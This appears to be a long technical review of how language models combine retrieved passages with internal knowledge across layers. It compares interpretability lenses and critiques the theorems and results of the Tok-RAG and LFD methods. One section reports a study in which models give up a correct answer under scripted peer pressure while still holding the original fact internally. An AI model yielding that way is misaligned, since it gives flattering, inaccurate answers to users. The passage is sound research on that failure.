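$$p^l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h^l + b_l)\big)$$

Developers train the lens to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This training rewards the use of any information that helps predict the final answer, including information that the model itself doesn't use.

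The choice of lens can greatly change the layer at which an answer seems to appear. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to Llama-2-7B-chat, without retrieved passages. Correct answers appeared around layer 20. Wrong answers appeared only in the last two layers under the logit lens, but before layer 20 under the tuned lens. In one example, about the profession of the mathematician Isaac Barrow, the tuned lens showed the start of the wrong answer from the first layer. Xu and colleagues used the logit lens, so the rise in $D^l$ from layer 24 may partly reflect when answers become readable through that lens.

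### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that measures the effect of a hidden state on later output. They ask how a tiny change to the hidden state at layer $l$ would shift the final hidden states at the same position and at later ones. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 texts to get one matrix per layer:

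$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{l}_{t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p^l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h^l)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and $t$ and $t'$ are token positions. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

One test prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before naming its colour. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but word fragments in the lower ones. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, without first giving "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_l$, which is the same for every input. This may help explain why the wrong answer in the Barrow example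 began with "not", a common word after "It is".

Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction on these multi-step prompts. The Jacobian lens therefore seems better at finding information that the model uses. It is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength because they didn't design the lens to predict the output.

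It has several limits that matter for retrieval:

- Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model has nothing readable there or the lens fails to read it.
- When they removed the strongest Jacobian-lens directions from Sonnet 4.5, multi-step reasoning collapsed, but accuracy on SQuAD, where the answer is a span of the passage, hardly changed. A model can apparently extract an answer from a passage using information outside these directions.
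- Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the average Jacobian can behave unlike any of the individual ones. It favours directions whose effects are large, steady across positions and consistent across contexts, such as the topic of a document. A city name that matters for a single word may be harder to detect.

The LessWrong post *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not replicate on GPT-2, a much smaller model. Like the other lenses, the method cannot establish a cause by itself, as *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) points out. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers can use its directions to intervene in the network.

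### An original premise that survives a changed answer

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used the Jacobian lens to study models that give up a correct answer under pressure. Their questions have an unstated intermediate step, or *bridge*. For "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", the bridge is Spain. After the model answers correctly, three scripted peers assert the same wrong answer, and the model answers again. This resembles retrieval with a misleading passage, because text in the prompt contradicts what the model knows.

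Ni and Zou read the hidden state just before the second answer. They counted how often the original bridge was among the lens's top 100 tokens and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. These are the results for models that gave in:

| Model | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
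| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, the original bridge was still readable while the model output its peers' answer. The last column comes from a control in which the model no longer had access to its own first answer. All four models still represented the bridge in this control, so they must have been able to derive it again from the question.

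The gap between the lenses is less solid than it appears in the table. With a cutoff at the top 10 tokens, the Jacobian-lens score drops to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. Without any cutoff, the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens only in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama. A low score is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator told the models which answer to give, the bridge scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the rest, although they had been given no evidence for a different answer.

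Ni and Zou then added the surviving bridge's direction to the hidden state to test whether the bridge could still affect the answer. This brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they used an unrelated entity's direction. Adding the bridge's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama. So at least in the Qwen models, text in the prompt can determine the output while usable internal knowledge remains in the hidden state. If something similar happens with retrieved passages, then even if "Sydney" disappeared from a logit-lens reading, that would not show that the passage had erased it.

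### Interventions that could separate the accounts

Blocking position 17 from attending to the passage in the last layers would test whether the model had already copied the city to that position. Even if the model still answered "Canberra", it might be combining the city with internal knowledge in those layers.

To test for takeover, one could leave attention unchanged and replace the late feed-forward outputs at position 17 with their average over unrelated prompts. If those blocks add support for "Sydney", the replacement should raise the score of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney". To test for combination, one would need to vary both sources, using passages that name different cities and facts that the model knows well or barely at all. If the late blocks combine the sources, what they add should depend on both. If they add the same support for "Sydney" whatever the passage contains, they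 are supplying internal knowledge independently of the passage.

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) gave Llama-2-7B 1,000 SQuAD questions with their paragraphs. At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. This no longer reduced accuracy from layers 25 to 27 on. Skipping the attention blocks entirely from layer 27 on also did not reduce accuracy.

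This is good evidence that Llama-2-7B has copied what it needs by about layer 27, shortly after attention to the passages peaks at layer 23. It also suggests that the model doesn't need to attend to any of the prefix in the last few layers, because the random vectors replaced the question too. The model could still combine retrieved text with its own knowledge in those layers, but only using information already at the last position or in the feed-forward weights.

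On the same questions, by contrast, Mistral-7B's accuracy never fully recovered with random vectors. Even a milder change, freezing the earlier tokens' hidden states from some layer on, reduced accuracy unless it started at layer 30 of 32. Yet Xu and colleagues found that Mistral's attention to SQuAD passages falls after layer 24, much as it does in the other models. Two models with similar attention curves can therefore differ in how long they depend on earlier tokens.

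In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to blocking a single source in a window of layers. They gave Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, short prompts that state a name and then ask for it, and they removed attention to the name in windows of eight layers. Removing it in the first half of the model caused few failures. The most damaging windows were just after the midpoint and at the end, while those near layer 24 did little harm in most prompts. The model therefore still relied on attention to the name in its last layers, which contradicts a simple version of the already-copied account.

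Another of their results looks like a small case of combining the prompt with internal knowledge. They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name but let the last position attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". "George" was not in the prompt, so it must have come from the model's internal knowledge.

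*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) masked attention to the input from a given layer onward. Models could translate without the instructions and examples from a much earlier layer than without the whole input, which includes the sentence to translate. With retrieved passages, *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) found that blocking attention to the answer words lowered the answer's probability by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. None of these experiments blocks attention in a window of late layers when the passage contradicts the model's own knowledge, though that test would best separate the three accounts.

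Such an experiment would need to block more than the last position's attention, because information can still reach that position through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this problem in models that process images and text, where blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. The experiment would also need a control, because a block can do damage simply by disturbing the computation. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which blocks attention in windows of four layers, also blocks other connections in the same layers for this purpose.

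Blocking attention can also lead to the opposite error, underestimating its role. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), late feed-forward layers increased their support for the answers when the last token could not attend to itself. A model that still answers "Canberra" with attention blocked may be compensating for the lost attention, so the experimenter would need to check whether the feed-forward outputs changed too.

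## The theory of combined distributions and the decoding method built on it

Xu and colleagues built their layer rule into Tok-RAG, a decoding method (a procedure for choosing each output token). Tok-RAG runs the model with and without the retrieved text and, when the two outputs differ, chooses between them based partly on attention at layer $l^*$. If Tok-RAG works because it uses the right layer, its results are indirect evidence that fusion happens in the late layers. Xu and colleagues also justify the decision rule with three theorems based on a probability model of retrieval.

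### The next token as a mixture over concepts

The model comes from research on in-context learning, in which language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed that a language model acts as if it first infers a *latent concept*, an unobserved variable that governs how a text continues, and then predicts the next token given that concept.

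Xu and colleagues apply this to retrieval. If $z$ is a concept and $\mathcal Z$ is the set of all concepts, the prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(x_i \mid R, x_{1:i-1}) = \int_{\mathcal Z} p(x_i \mid R, x_{1:i-1}, z)\; p(z \mid R, x_{1:i-1})\, dz$$

They then single out one concept, $z^*$, which the model takes from the retrieved text. Writing $\beta$ for its probability, $p(z^* \mid R, x_{1:i-1})$, the average splits in two:

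$$p(x_i \mid R, x_{1:i-1}) = \beta\, p(x_i \mid R, x_{1:i-1}, z^*) + \Phi(x_i)$$

$\Phi$ collects the contributions of all the other concepts. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6, $z^*$ predicts "Canberra" with certainty, and every other concept predicts "Sydney". The model then gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4.

Xu and colleagues treat the $z^*$ term as the distribution from the retrieved text and $\Phi$ as the distribution in the language model, and they call the sum distribution fusion. These labels are imprecise because both terms depend on $R$ and use the trained weights. More importantly, the equation doesn't show which layers do the combining. It has no term for layers, and because it is the law of total probability, it holds for any network that outputs probabilities, wherever in the network the combining takes place.

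Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether real models have a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, the learner's average prediction should not drift as it extends the data with its own samples. In three experiments, they found violations of this property, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Retrieved passages are not interchangeable examples, so this doesn't directly refute the retrieval model, but it weakens the case for borrowing the assumption.

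### Benefit and detriment

The next step is to work out how much weight the other concepts get relative to $z^*$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a concept given the prompt is proportional to its prior probability $p(z)$ times the probability it assigns to the prompt. Relative to $z^*$, each concept's prior is therefore multiplied by $\exp(v(z))$, where

$$v(z) = \ln \frac{p(R, x_{1:i-1} \mid z)}{p(R, x_{1:i-1} \mid z^*)}$$

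Xu and colleagues now drop the prefix and treat the $n$ passages as independent given the concept, which turns $v(z)$ into a sum of log ratios, one per passage. With many passages, the sum approaches $n$ times the average log ratio under $p_R$, the distribution a model would learn if trained only on the retrieved passages.

To rewrite that average, they use the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from a distribution $P$:

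$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, has no upper limit and, unlike the JSD, changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places. Adding and subtracting $\ln p_R(r)$ inside the average gives

$$v(z) \approx -n\,\big[\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p_R(r) \,\|\, p(r \mid z))}_{b,\ \text{benefit}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p_R(r) \,\|\, p(r \mid z^*))}_{d,\ \text{detriment}}\big]$$

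The *benefit* $b$ is large when the passages differ from what the model would write under its other concepts, and so add new information. The *detriment* $d$ is large when the passages differ even from what the model would write under the concept it took from them. Xu and colleagues interpret the detriment as the model's resistance to text that contradicts its own knowledge.

In a toy case, there are two possible passages, one naming Canberra as the capital and one naming Sydney. Their probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) under $p_R$, (0.8, 0.2) under $z^*$ and (0.3, 0.7) under a rival concept. Then $b$ is about 0.794, $d$ is about 0.037, and $b - d$ is about 0.757. If the two concepts started out equally probable, one passage would leave the rival with 0.47 times the weight of $z^*$, so $\beta$ would be 0.68. Five passages would leave it with 0.023 times the weight, so $\beta$ would be 0.98.

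Xu and colleagues lose that difference when they replace the equation with a "proportional to" sign and drop $n$. The omission matters because $n$ is in an exponent and determines how far the retrieved text outweighs everything else, although dropping a constant factor is harmless in many derivations.

They drop other terms that may be just as large:

- Each boundary between passages contributes a factor that they treat as a constant. There are about $n$ of these factors, so their combined logarithm can grow as fast as $n(b - d)$, the term that they keep. Xie and colleagues handled the same problem by requiring the KL signal to exceed explicit error terms, and their result is a limit as the number of examples grows. In several of their tasks, Xu and colleagues give the model five passages.
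- To remove the prefix, they assume a minimum probability $c_1$ for each token and then apply that minimum to the whole prefix. Probabilities multiply along a text, so a minimum of 0.01 per token becomes $10^{-20}$ for the ten-token prefix in the Canberra example. The logarithm of the dropped ratio could then be as large as 46, where the proof allows only 4.6.

Losing the prefix causes a deeper problem. The stated purpose of the theory is to predict, token by token, whether retrieval helps or harms. But neither $b$ nor $d$ contains $x_i$ or the words before it, so for a given set of passages and a given pair of concepts, both are the same at every token of the answer.

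The names "benefit" and "detriment" also imply more than the KL terms measure. In the first version of the paper, a benefit is a case where the model is wrong without retrieval and right with it, and a detriment is the reverse. The KL terms measure disagreement, regardless of which source is correct. Xu and colleagues justify the word "benefit" by assuming that the passages are perfect. If $z^*$ is the concept that fits the passages best, which is the natural reading of a concept taken from them, then $d$ can never exceed $b$, and retrieval could never do harm.

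### Theorem 1: how close the output is to the passages

The theorems compare the model's prediction with two others. One is $p_R(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$, what the passages alone would predict, and the other is $p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$, what the model predicts without them. The distance is the sum of absolute differences over the vocabulary, which runs from 0 to 2:

$$\Delta_R = \lVert p(x_i \mid R, x_{1:i-1}) - p_R(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) \rVert_1$$

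$$\Delta_0 = \lVert p(x_i \mid R, x_{1:i-1}) - p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) \rVert_1$$

Theorem 1 puts limits on the distance from the passages:

$$\lVert \Phi \rVert_1 - \sqrt{2d} \;\le\; \Delta_R \;\le\; \lVert \Phi \rVert_1 + \sqrt{2d}$$

The output differs from the passages by roughly the total weight of the model's other concepts, within a margin that depends on the detriment. Benefit affects this difference through $\Phi$, because a larger $b - d$ reduces the weight of those concepts.

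The earlier toy mixture contradicts this. $\Phi$ sums to $1 - \beta$ over the vocabulary, which is 0.4 here. If $z^*$ matches the passages perfectly, $d$ is zero, and the theorem's upper and lower limits on $\Delta_R$ are both 0.4. But the output is (0.6, 0.4) and the passages predict (1, 0), so the distance is 0.8, which is above the upper limit. If the other concepts had also predicted "Canberra", the distance would have been 0, which is below the lower limit.

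The error is in a step where Xu and colleagues bound the distance between $\beta P$ and $Q$ by $\beta$ times the distance between $P$ and $Q$. When $P$ and $Q$ are equal, this bound is zero, but the true distance is $1 - \beta$. If the other steps hold, a valid upper bound is $2(1-\beta) + \beta\sqrt{2d}$, which gives 0.8 here. The corrected bound still supports the theorem's sensible idea that the output approaches the passages' prediction as the retrieved concept gains weight.

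### Theorems 2 and 3: from distance to a decision

Theorem 2 links the distance to the balance of benefit and detriment:

$$b - d \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\Delta_R}$$

Xu and colleagues describe the relation between $b - d$ and $1/\Delta_R$ as an approximate positive correlation, meaning that the more benefit exceeds detriment, the closer the output should be to the passages. The two cannot be strictly proportional, because $b - d$ can be zero or negative and $1/\Delta_R$ is never below 0.5.

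The proof replaces $\lVert \Phi \rVert_1$ with $\exp(-(b-d))$ and concludes that both limits on $\Delta_R$ fall as $b - d$ rises. But the lower limit, $\exp(-(b-d)) - \sqrt{2d}$, often rises instead. For example, if $b$ stays at 1 and $d$ drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the lower limit rises from about −0.39 to −0.04, while the upper limit falls from about 1.61 to 0.85. A negative lower limit on a distance gives no information, so the argument depends on the upper limit. The distance itself can still rise or fall as its upper limit falls.

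Under the decision rule in Theorem 3, benefit outweighs detriment when the output is closer to the passages than to the model's prediction without them ($\Delta_R < \Delta_0$). The reverse is true when the output is closer to that prediction, and the two balance when the distances are equal.

The proof starts from $b = d$. It derives first that each passage has the same probability under both concepts, then that the passages and the model without retrieval predict the same next token, and finally that the two distances are equal. Neither of the first two steps is valid. The equation $b = d$ concerns an average, which can be zero because its terms cancel. For example, one passage might be twice as likely under one concept as under the other, and another passage half as likely. Equal passage probabilities don't imply equal next-token predictions either. "Canberra and Sydney are cities in Australia"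 might be equally likely under a concept about capitals and a concept about large cities, but the two concepts would lead to different completions of "The capital is".

The argument also holds in only one direction. A rule that infers benefit from distances needs the converse, which fails for a simple mixture. If the passages predict (1, 0), the model alone predicts (0, 1) and the combined output is (0.5, 0.5), the combined output is at distance 1 from each prediction, although the two predictions don't overlap at all. The equal distances don't show whether the retrieved text is helpful.

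This leaves a plausible heuristic, which is to use the retrieved text when it has moved the model's output close to itself. The heuristic can fail when the text is wrong. If the passage falsely named Melbourne as the capital of Australia and the model followed it, the output would be close to the passage, and the rule would choose "Melbourne".

### How Tok-RAG chooses a token

Tok-RAG generates two continuations in parallel, one with the passages in the prompt and one without. When both runs propose the same token, it keeps that token. If the run with the passage proposes "Canberra" after "The capital is" and the run without it proposes "Sydney", Tok-RAG already has both output distributions but still needs an estimate of $p_R$, the prediction based on the passages alone.

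It builds the estimate at layer $l^*$ from two scores for each passage token. $\mathrm{Att}$ is the attention that the current position pays to it, rescaled so that the scores over all passage tokens sum to one. $\mathrm{WordSim}$ is based on how similar the token's word embedding is to that of one particular word, the word whose logit-lens score rises most between $l^*$ and the final layer. If "Canberra" rises most, passage tokens similar to "Canberra" score highest. Tok-RAG multiplies the two scores token by token and applies a softmax:

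$$p_R = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Att} \odot \mathrm{WordSim})$$

Taken literally, this formula loses most of the information in the scores. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, as does their product, so the final softmax can make one token at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as another. With 500 passage tokens, a token that received half of the total for each score would end up with a probability of about 0.0026, compared with 0.002 if all tokens were equally probable. However, Xu and colleagues describe the weights in the next step as logits, so they may use the products from before the softmax, in which case the same token would have nearly all the weight.

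Tok-RAG then converts each of the three distributions to a vector, a weighted average of word embeddings. It compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which replaces the distances in the theorems. If the vector for the run with retrieval is at least as similar to the passage vector as to the vector for the run without retrieval, Tok-RAG keeps "Canberra". Otherwise it takes "Sydney". It adds the chosen token to the prefix of both runs and repeats the process.

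One of the paper's examples asks where US Highway 1 starts and ends. For the first end, the run with retrieval predicted "Fort", for Fort Kent, Maine, and the run without it predicted "Chicago". Later in the sentence, the run with retrieval predicted "New West, Florida", and the run without it predicted "Key West". Tok-RAG took "Fort" from the run with retrieval and "Key" from the run without it, and got both ends right. The example supports choosing token by token, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the passages were the same throughout and $b$ and $d$ don't depend on the token.

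### Results on single tokens and on whole answers

To test the choice itself, Xu and colleagues gave both runs the same correct prefix and collected the tokens on which the runs disagreed. A case counted as positive if the run with retrieval was right. All others counted as negative, including those where both runs were wrong, so a negative case does not always mean that retrieval did harm. The test used the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles, long-form answers (ASQA), biographies and Natural Questions. The table gives the AUC in per cent, where guessing would score 50, with the best competing method in brackets.

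| Model | WikiText-103 | ASQA | Biographies | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 68.64 (65.93) | 72.28 (70.11) | 66.27 (65.78) | 57.92 (56.24) |
| Mistral-7B | 75.85 (73.98) | 71.51 (70.05) | 66.37 (65.68) | 58.52 (57.43) |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 81.89 (74.96) | 76.96 (71.23) | 64.08 (63.77) | 70.50 (69.72) |

Tok-RAG scores highest in all twelve comparisons. In most of them, the best competing score comes from a method that generates ten times per question, while Tok-RAG generates twice. But only two of the margins exceed three points, both with LLaMA-2-7B. On Natural Questions, the margin with that model is 0.78 points. Xu and colleagues measured the layer curves on this combination of model and data, so a method based on those curves might have had its clearest advantage there.

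To test whole answers, they used LLaMA-2-7B and varied the proportion of *hard negatives*, irrelevant passages that the search system ranked in its top ten. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Questions | Hard negatives | Standard retrieval | Best competing method | Tok-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 43.8 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | 0% | 81.9 | 82.5 | 85.7 |
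| WebQuestions | 100% | 23.9 | 30.7 | 32.9 |
| WebQuestions | 0% | 53.1 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| SQuAD | 100% | 8.6 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| SQuAD | 0% | 67.2 | 67.5 | 68.1 |

The competing methods either filter passages with an additional model or fine-tune the language model. Tok-RAG does neither, yet it outperforms them at all six noise levels on all three question sets. It uses more memory, 23.98 GB instead of 17.5 GB, because it performs two runs at once.

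Xu and colleagues report a mean accuracy over the three question sets of 51.96 for standard retrieval and 56.12 for Tok-RAG, a gain of 4.2 points. However, the 18 individual scores for standard retrieval average 51.41, which makes the gain 4.7 points. The paper's mean for the strongest competitor, a fine-tuned model called INFO-RAG, is one point too low. Its individual scores average 53.35, which is 2.8 points below Tok-RAG.

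### Whether the gains support the layer claim

Most of these results don't depend on where fusion happens. When every passage is irrelevant, a method improves on standard retrieval by taking more tokens from the run without passages. In the first version of the paper, the comparison on whole answers leaves out LLaMA-2-7B without retrieval, so readers can't see how much of the gain from 43.8 to 53.5 would have come from ignoring the passages entirely. In the single-token test on Natural Questions with LLaMA-2-7B, choosing whichever run gave its own token the higher probability scored 67.40, which is 3.1 points below Tok-RAG, without using any internal layer.

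When fixed layers replaced $l^*$ in an ablation, middle layers performed better than late ones. Xu and colleagues argue that the AUC declines after the turning point because the model has moved from matching to fusion, so attention no longer reflects what the passages predict.

However, using a later layer in this test changes both the layer from which Tok-RAG reads attention and the range of layers over which it looks for the fastest-rising word. That range shrinks as the layer moves later, and at the final layer it has no length, so no word rises. Some of the late decline could therefore come from a worse choice of word. Keeping the word chosen with $l^*$ and varying only the attention layer could separate the two effects.

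Even a decline caused entirely by attention would fit the other explanations of the late layers, because late attention would be a poor guide to the passages if the model had already copied the answer or if internal knowledge were taking over. The ablation also measures only the choice between two tokens after a correct prefix, so it doesn't show how much the layer matters for the accuracy of whole answers. The decoding results in *LFD* bear on that question, since choosing the layer dynamically beat choosing it at random by 3.11% on average.

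Methods can also combine the two sources without first finding a fusion layer. *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that produces one answer from internal knowledge and another from the documents, then merges them token by token during decoding. The method improved accuracy by up to 12.1% over other retrieval methods on five question-answering benchmarks.

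## Deleting the answer from the passage to see which layers respond

Removing the retrieved passages changes most of the prompt, so a difference in what the model computes could come from the passages' topic or length as well as from the answer in them. *LFD* (2025), by Yang Sun, Zhiyong Xie and colleagues, kept the passage in both prompts and deleted from one of them only the text that supports the correct answer. In the Canberra example, they would remove only the words that name the city. They then compared what each layer computed at the last position of the two prompts. Their main experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions.

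They repeated the comparison with 4, 8 and 12 unrelated Wikipedia documents added to both prompts, because earlier work had found that irrelevant text can make a model's answers more accurate.

### The noise-injection effect

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, placed the document with the answer directly before the question and put random documents in front of it. Llama-2 answered 56.42% of questions correctly with no random documents, 52.21% with four and 58.36% with twelve. When the document with the answer came first, farthest from the question, twelve random documents cut accuracy to 37.36%. They suspected that a model's attention can become too concentrated, and that random documents spread it out again.

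Sun and colleagues reasoned that if noise helps a model use the passage, the layers where noise increases the effect of deleting the answer should be the ones that use the passage.

That reasoning now looks weaker. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect, then eliminated it by changing the prompt and raising the output limit. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and the software cut off every output at 15 tokens. Many wrong outputs were truncated answers or needless refusals, which became rarer as random documents were added. With a chat-style prompt, a 100-token limit and neither instruction, Llama-2 scored 81.31% with the right document alone and 78.93% when 14 random ones were added.

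The example prompts in *LFD* also offer the "NO-RES" option, and without noise, Llama-2 scores 57.45% in that paper, so the experiments probably start with a similar handicap. This weakens the conclusions about noise more than the deletion test, because the test works just as well without irrelevant documents in the prompt.

### Two measures of the response

*SimHidden* is the cosine similarity between layer $l$'s feed-forward output for the original prompt, $h_l(P)$, and its output for the prompt without the answer, $h_l(\hat P)$. The lower it is, the more the deletion changed the direction of that layer's output. In Llama-2, SimHidden stays high in layers 1 to 14, falls through layers 15 to 26, and recovers by up to 0.1 in layers 27 to 32. The deletion produces a larger difference when the prompt contains more than eight irrelevant documents.

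For each head, Sun and colleagues take the attention weights at the last position, then recompute them after setting the scores of the answer text to minus infinity. *DiffAttn* is the JSD between the two sets of weights, averaged over the heads in a layer. They measured it only on inputs without irrelevant documents. In Llama-2, it is low in the early layers, peaks at layer 21, and then falls by up to about 0.06.

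They found similar curves in three other models: Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Layers | Little response | Similarity falls | Similarity partly recovers | DiffAttn greatest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 1–14 | 15–26 | 27–32 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1–14 | 15–29 | 30–32 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 1–16 | 17–27 | 28–30 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1–19 | 20–33 | 34–36 | 24 |

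Sun and colleagues conclude that early layers process local context, middle layers bring in external knowledge, and deep layers rely mainly on internal knowledge.

### DiffAttn is an attention share in another form

DiffAttn looks like a second kind of evidence, but as described it depends on only one number per head: the attention share $m$ on the answer text. Masking the answer gives its tokens zero weight, and the softmax divides every remaining weight by $1-m$. Since all the remaining weights change by the same factor, their individual values drop out of the JSD, which becomes

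$$J(m) = \tfrac12\left[m\ln 2 + (1-m)\ln\frac{2(1-m)}{2-m} + \ln\frac{2}{2-m}\right]$$

In the head from the earlier worked example, "Canberra" received 0.30 of the weight, so $J$ is about 0.117 regardless of how the head distributes the other 0.70. $J$ would be about 0.036 for a share of 0.1, about 0.216 for a share of 0.5, and $\ln 2$ for a share of 1.

$J$ rises with $m$, and when $m is at most one half, $J$ is between 0.35 and 0.43 times $m$. A layer's DiffAttn is therefore roughly proportional to the average share of its attention that falls on the answer. If the JSD is in nats and most heads stay below one half, the fall of 0.06 after layer 21 corresponds to a drop of about 0.11 to 0.17 in that share.

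So layer 21 is another peak layer, close to the one near layer 23 that Xu and colleagues found for whole passages. Measuring attention to the answer text alone is still an improvement, because an attention sink at the start of the prompt cannot inflate the curve.

SimHidden is separate evidence because it compares two actual runs and captures any effect of the deletion that reaches the last position. In all four models, similarity keeps falling for five to nine layers after DiffAttn peaks. The last position may have taken in much of the answer by then, with the later layers processing that copy. It may also still be collecting information from the answer, since attention to the answer declines gradually.

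Sun and colleagues do not report deleting an equally long stretch of the passage that doesn't support the answer. Deleting any stretch would change the hidden states to some extent, so without this control the size of the response is harder to interpret.

### Does the late recovery show internal knowledge?

The claim about deep layers rests on the recovery in SimHidden and the fall in DiffAttn. SimHidden shows how much the answer text affects a layer's output, and DiffAttn shows how much attention that text receives. Neither metric measures internal knowledge, and the effect and the attention can both decline for other reasons.

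Cosine similarity can rise even when the effect of the deletion has not shrunk. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is the score for "Canberra" and the second is the score for "Sydney". The run with the answer is at (1, 0) and the run without it is at (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If a late layer adds (2, 2) to both, they move to (3, 2) and (2, 3), and their similarity rises to 0.92. Before the final normalisation, "Canberra" still leads by one point in the run with the answer, and "Sydney" still leads by one point in the run without it.

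This example assumes that $h_l$ is the running hidden state. Sun and colleagues call it a feed-forward output, but they write that differences between the runs accumulate in deeper layers, which suggests that it includes the residual stream. If $h_l$ were only what the block adds, a recovery would mean that the late blocks add similar vectors in both runs. That would be better evidence that the late blocks add something that doesn't depend on the passage, but it wouldn't show that they add facts. The late layers also prepare the next word, so the vectors might be similar because both answers begin with the same word, such as "The".

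If the layer experiment used the same prompt as the paper's examples, including the "NO-RES" instruction, deleting the answer also changed the model's task from answering to refusing. SimHidden would then partly measure the difference between answering and refusing. Noise could increase this difference without helping the model read the passage. Mazuryk and colleagues report that random documents reduce needless refusals when the answer is present, so the two runs would more often end in different outputs.

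Small changes in SimHidden should also be read with caution because a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. In later layers of the older language models studied in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), one to five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in cosine similarity. In layer 11 of BERT, similarities recomputed with one dimension removed explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. Nobody has shown that this happens in the four models here, but recomputing SimHidden without its most influential dimensions would be an easy way to check a recovery of 0.1.

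### Choosing a layer and adding it to the output

If deep layers override the passage with internal knowledge, a prediction taken just before those layers should be useful. *Layer Fused Decoding* (LFD) combines the logit-lens reading of one intermediate layer with the model's final prediction.

To choose the layer, Sun and colleagues define an *internal knowledge score*. They apply the logit lens before and after each feed-forward block and compute the JSD between the two readings:

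$$\mathrm{IKS}_l = \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_l^{\text{in}},\, p_l^{\text{out}}\big)$$

LFD picks the layer with the lowest score among the even-numbered layers in the second half of the network. ReDeEP, a method for detecting false statements in retrieval-augmented answers, uses a similar score.

The name is accurate only if whatever a feed-forward block changes comes from internal knowledge. Earlier research found that these blocks store facts, but a block could also be converting an answer copied from the passage into a form that the output matrix can map to words, which would also give it a high score. The score includes no measure of the retrieved text, so LFD selects a layer where the feed-forward block changes the word prediction little, whether or not the passage influences that layer.

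Once it has chosen layer $i$, LFD adds the two log-probabilities for each token and applies a softmax:

$$f(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\ln p^{i}(t) + \ln p^{L}(t)\big)$$

This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to one. If the final layer gives "Canberra" 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.6, but layer $i$ gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the products are 0.32 and 0.12. Rescaling gives "Canberra" 0.73, which makes it the more likely answer.

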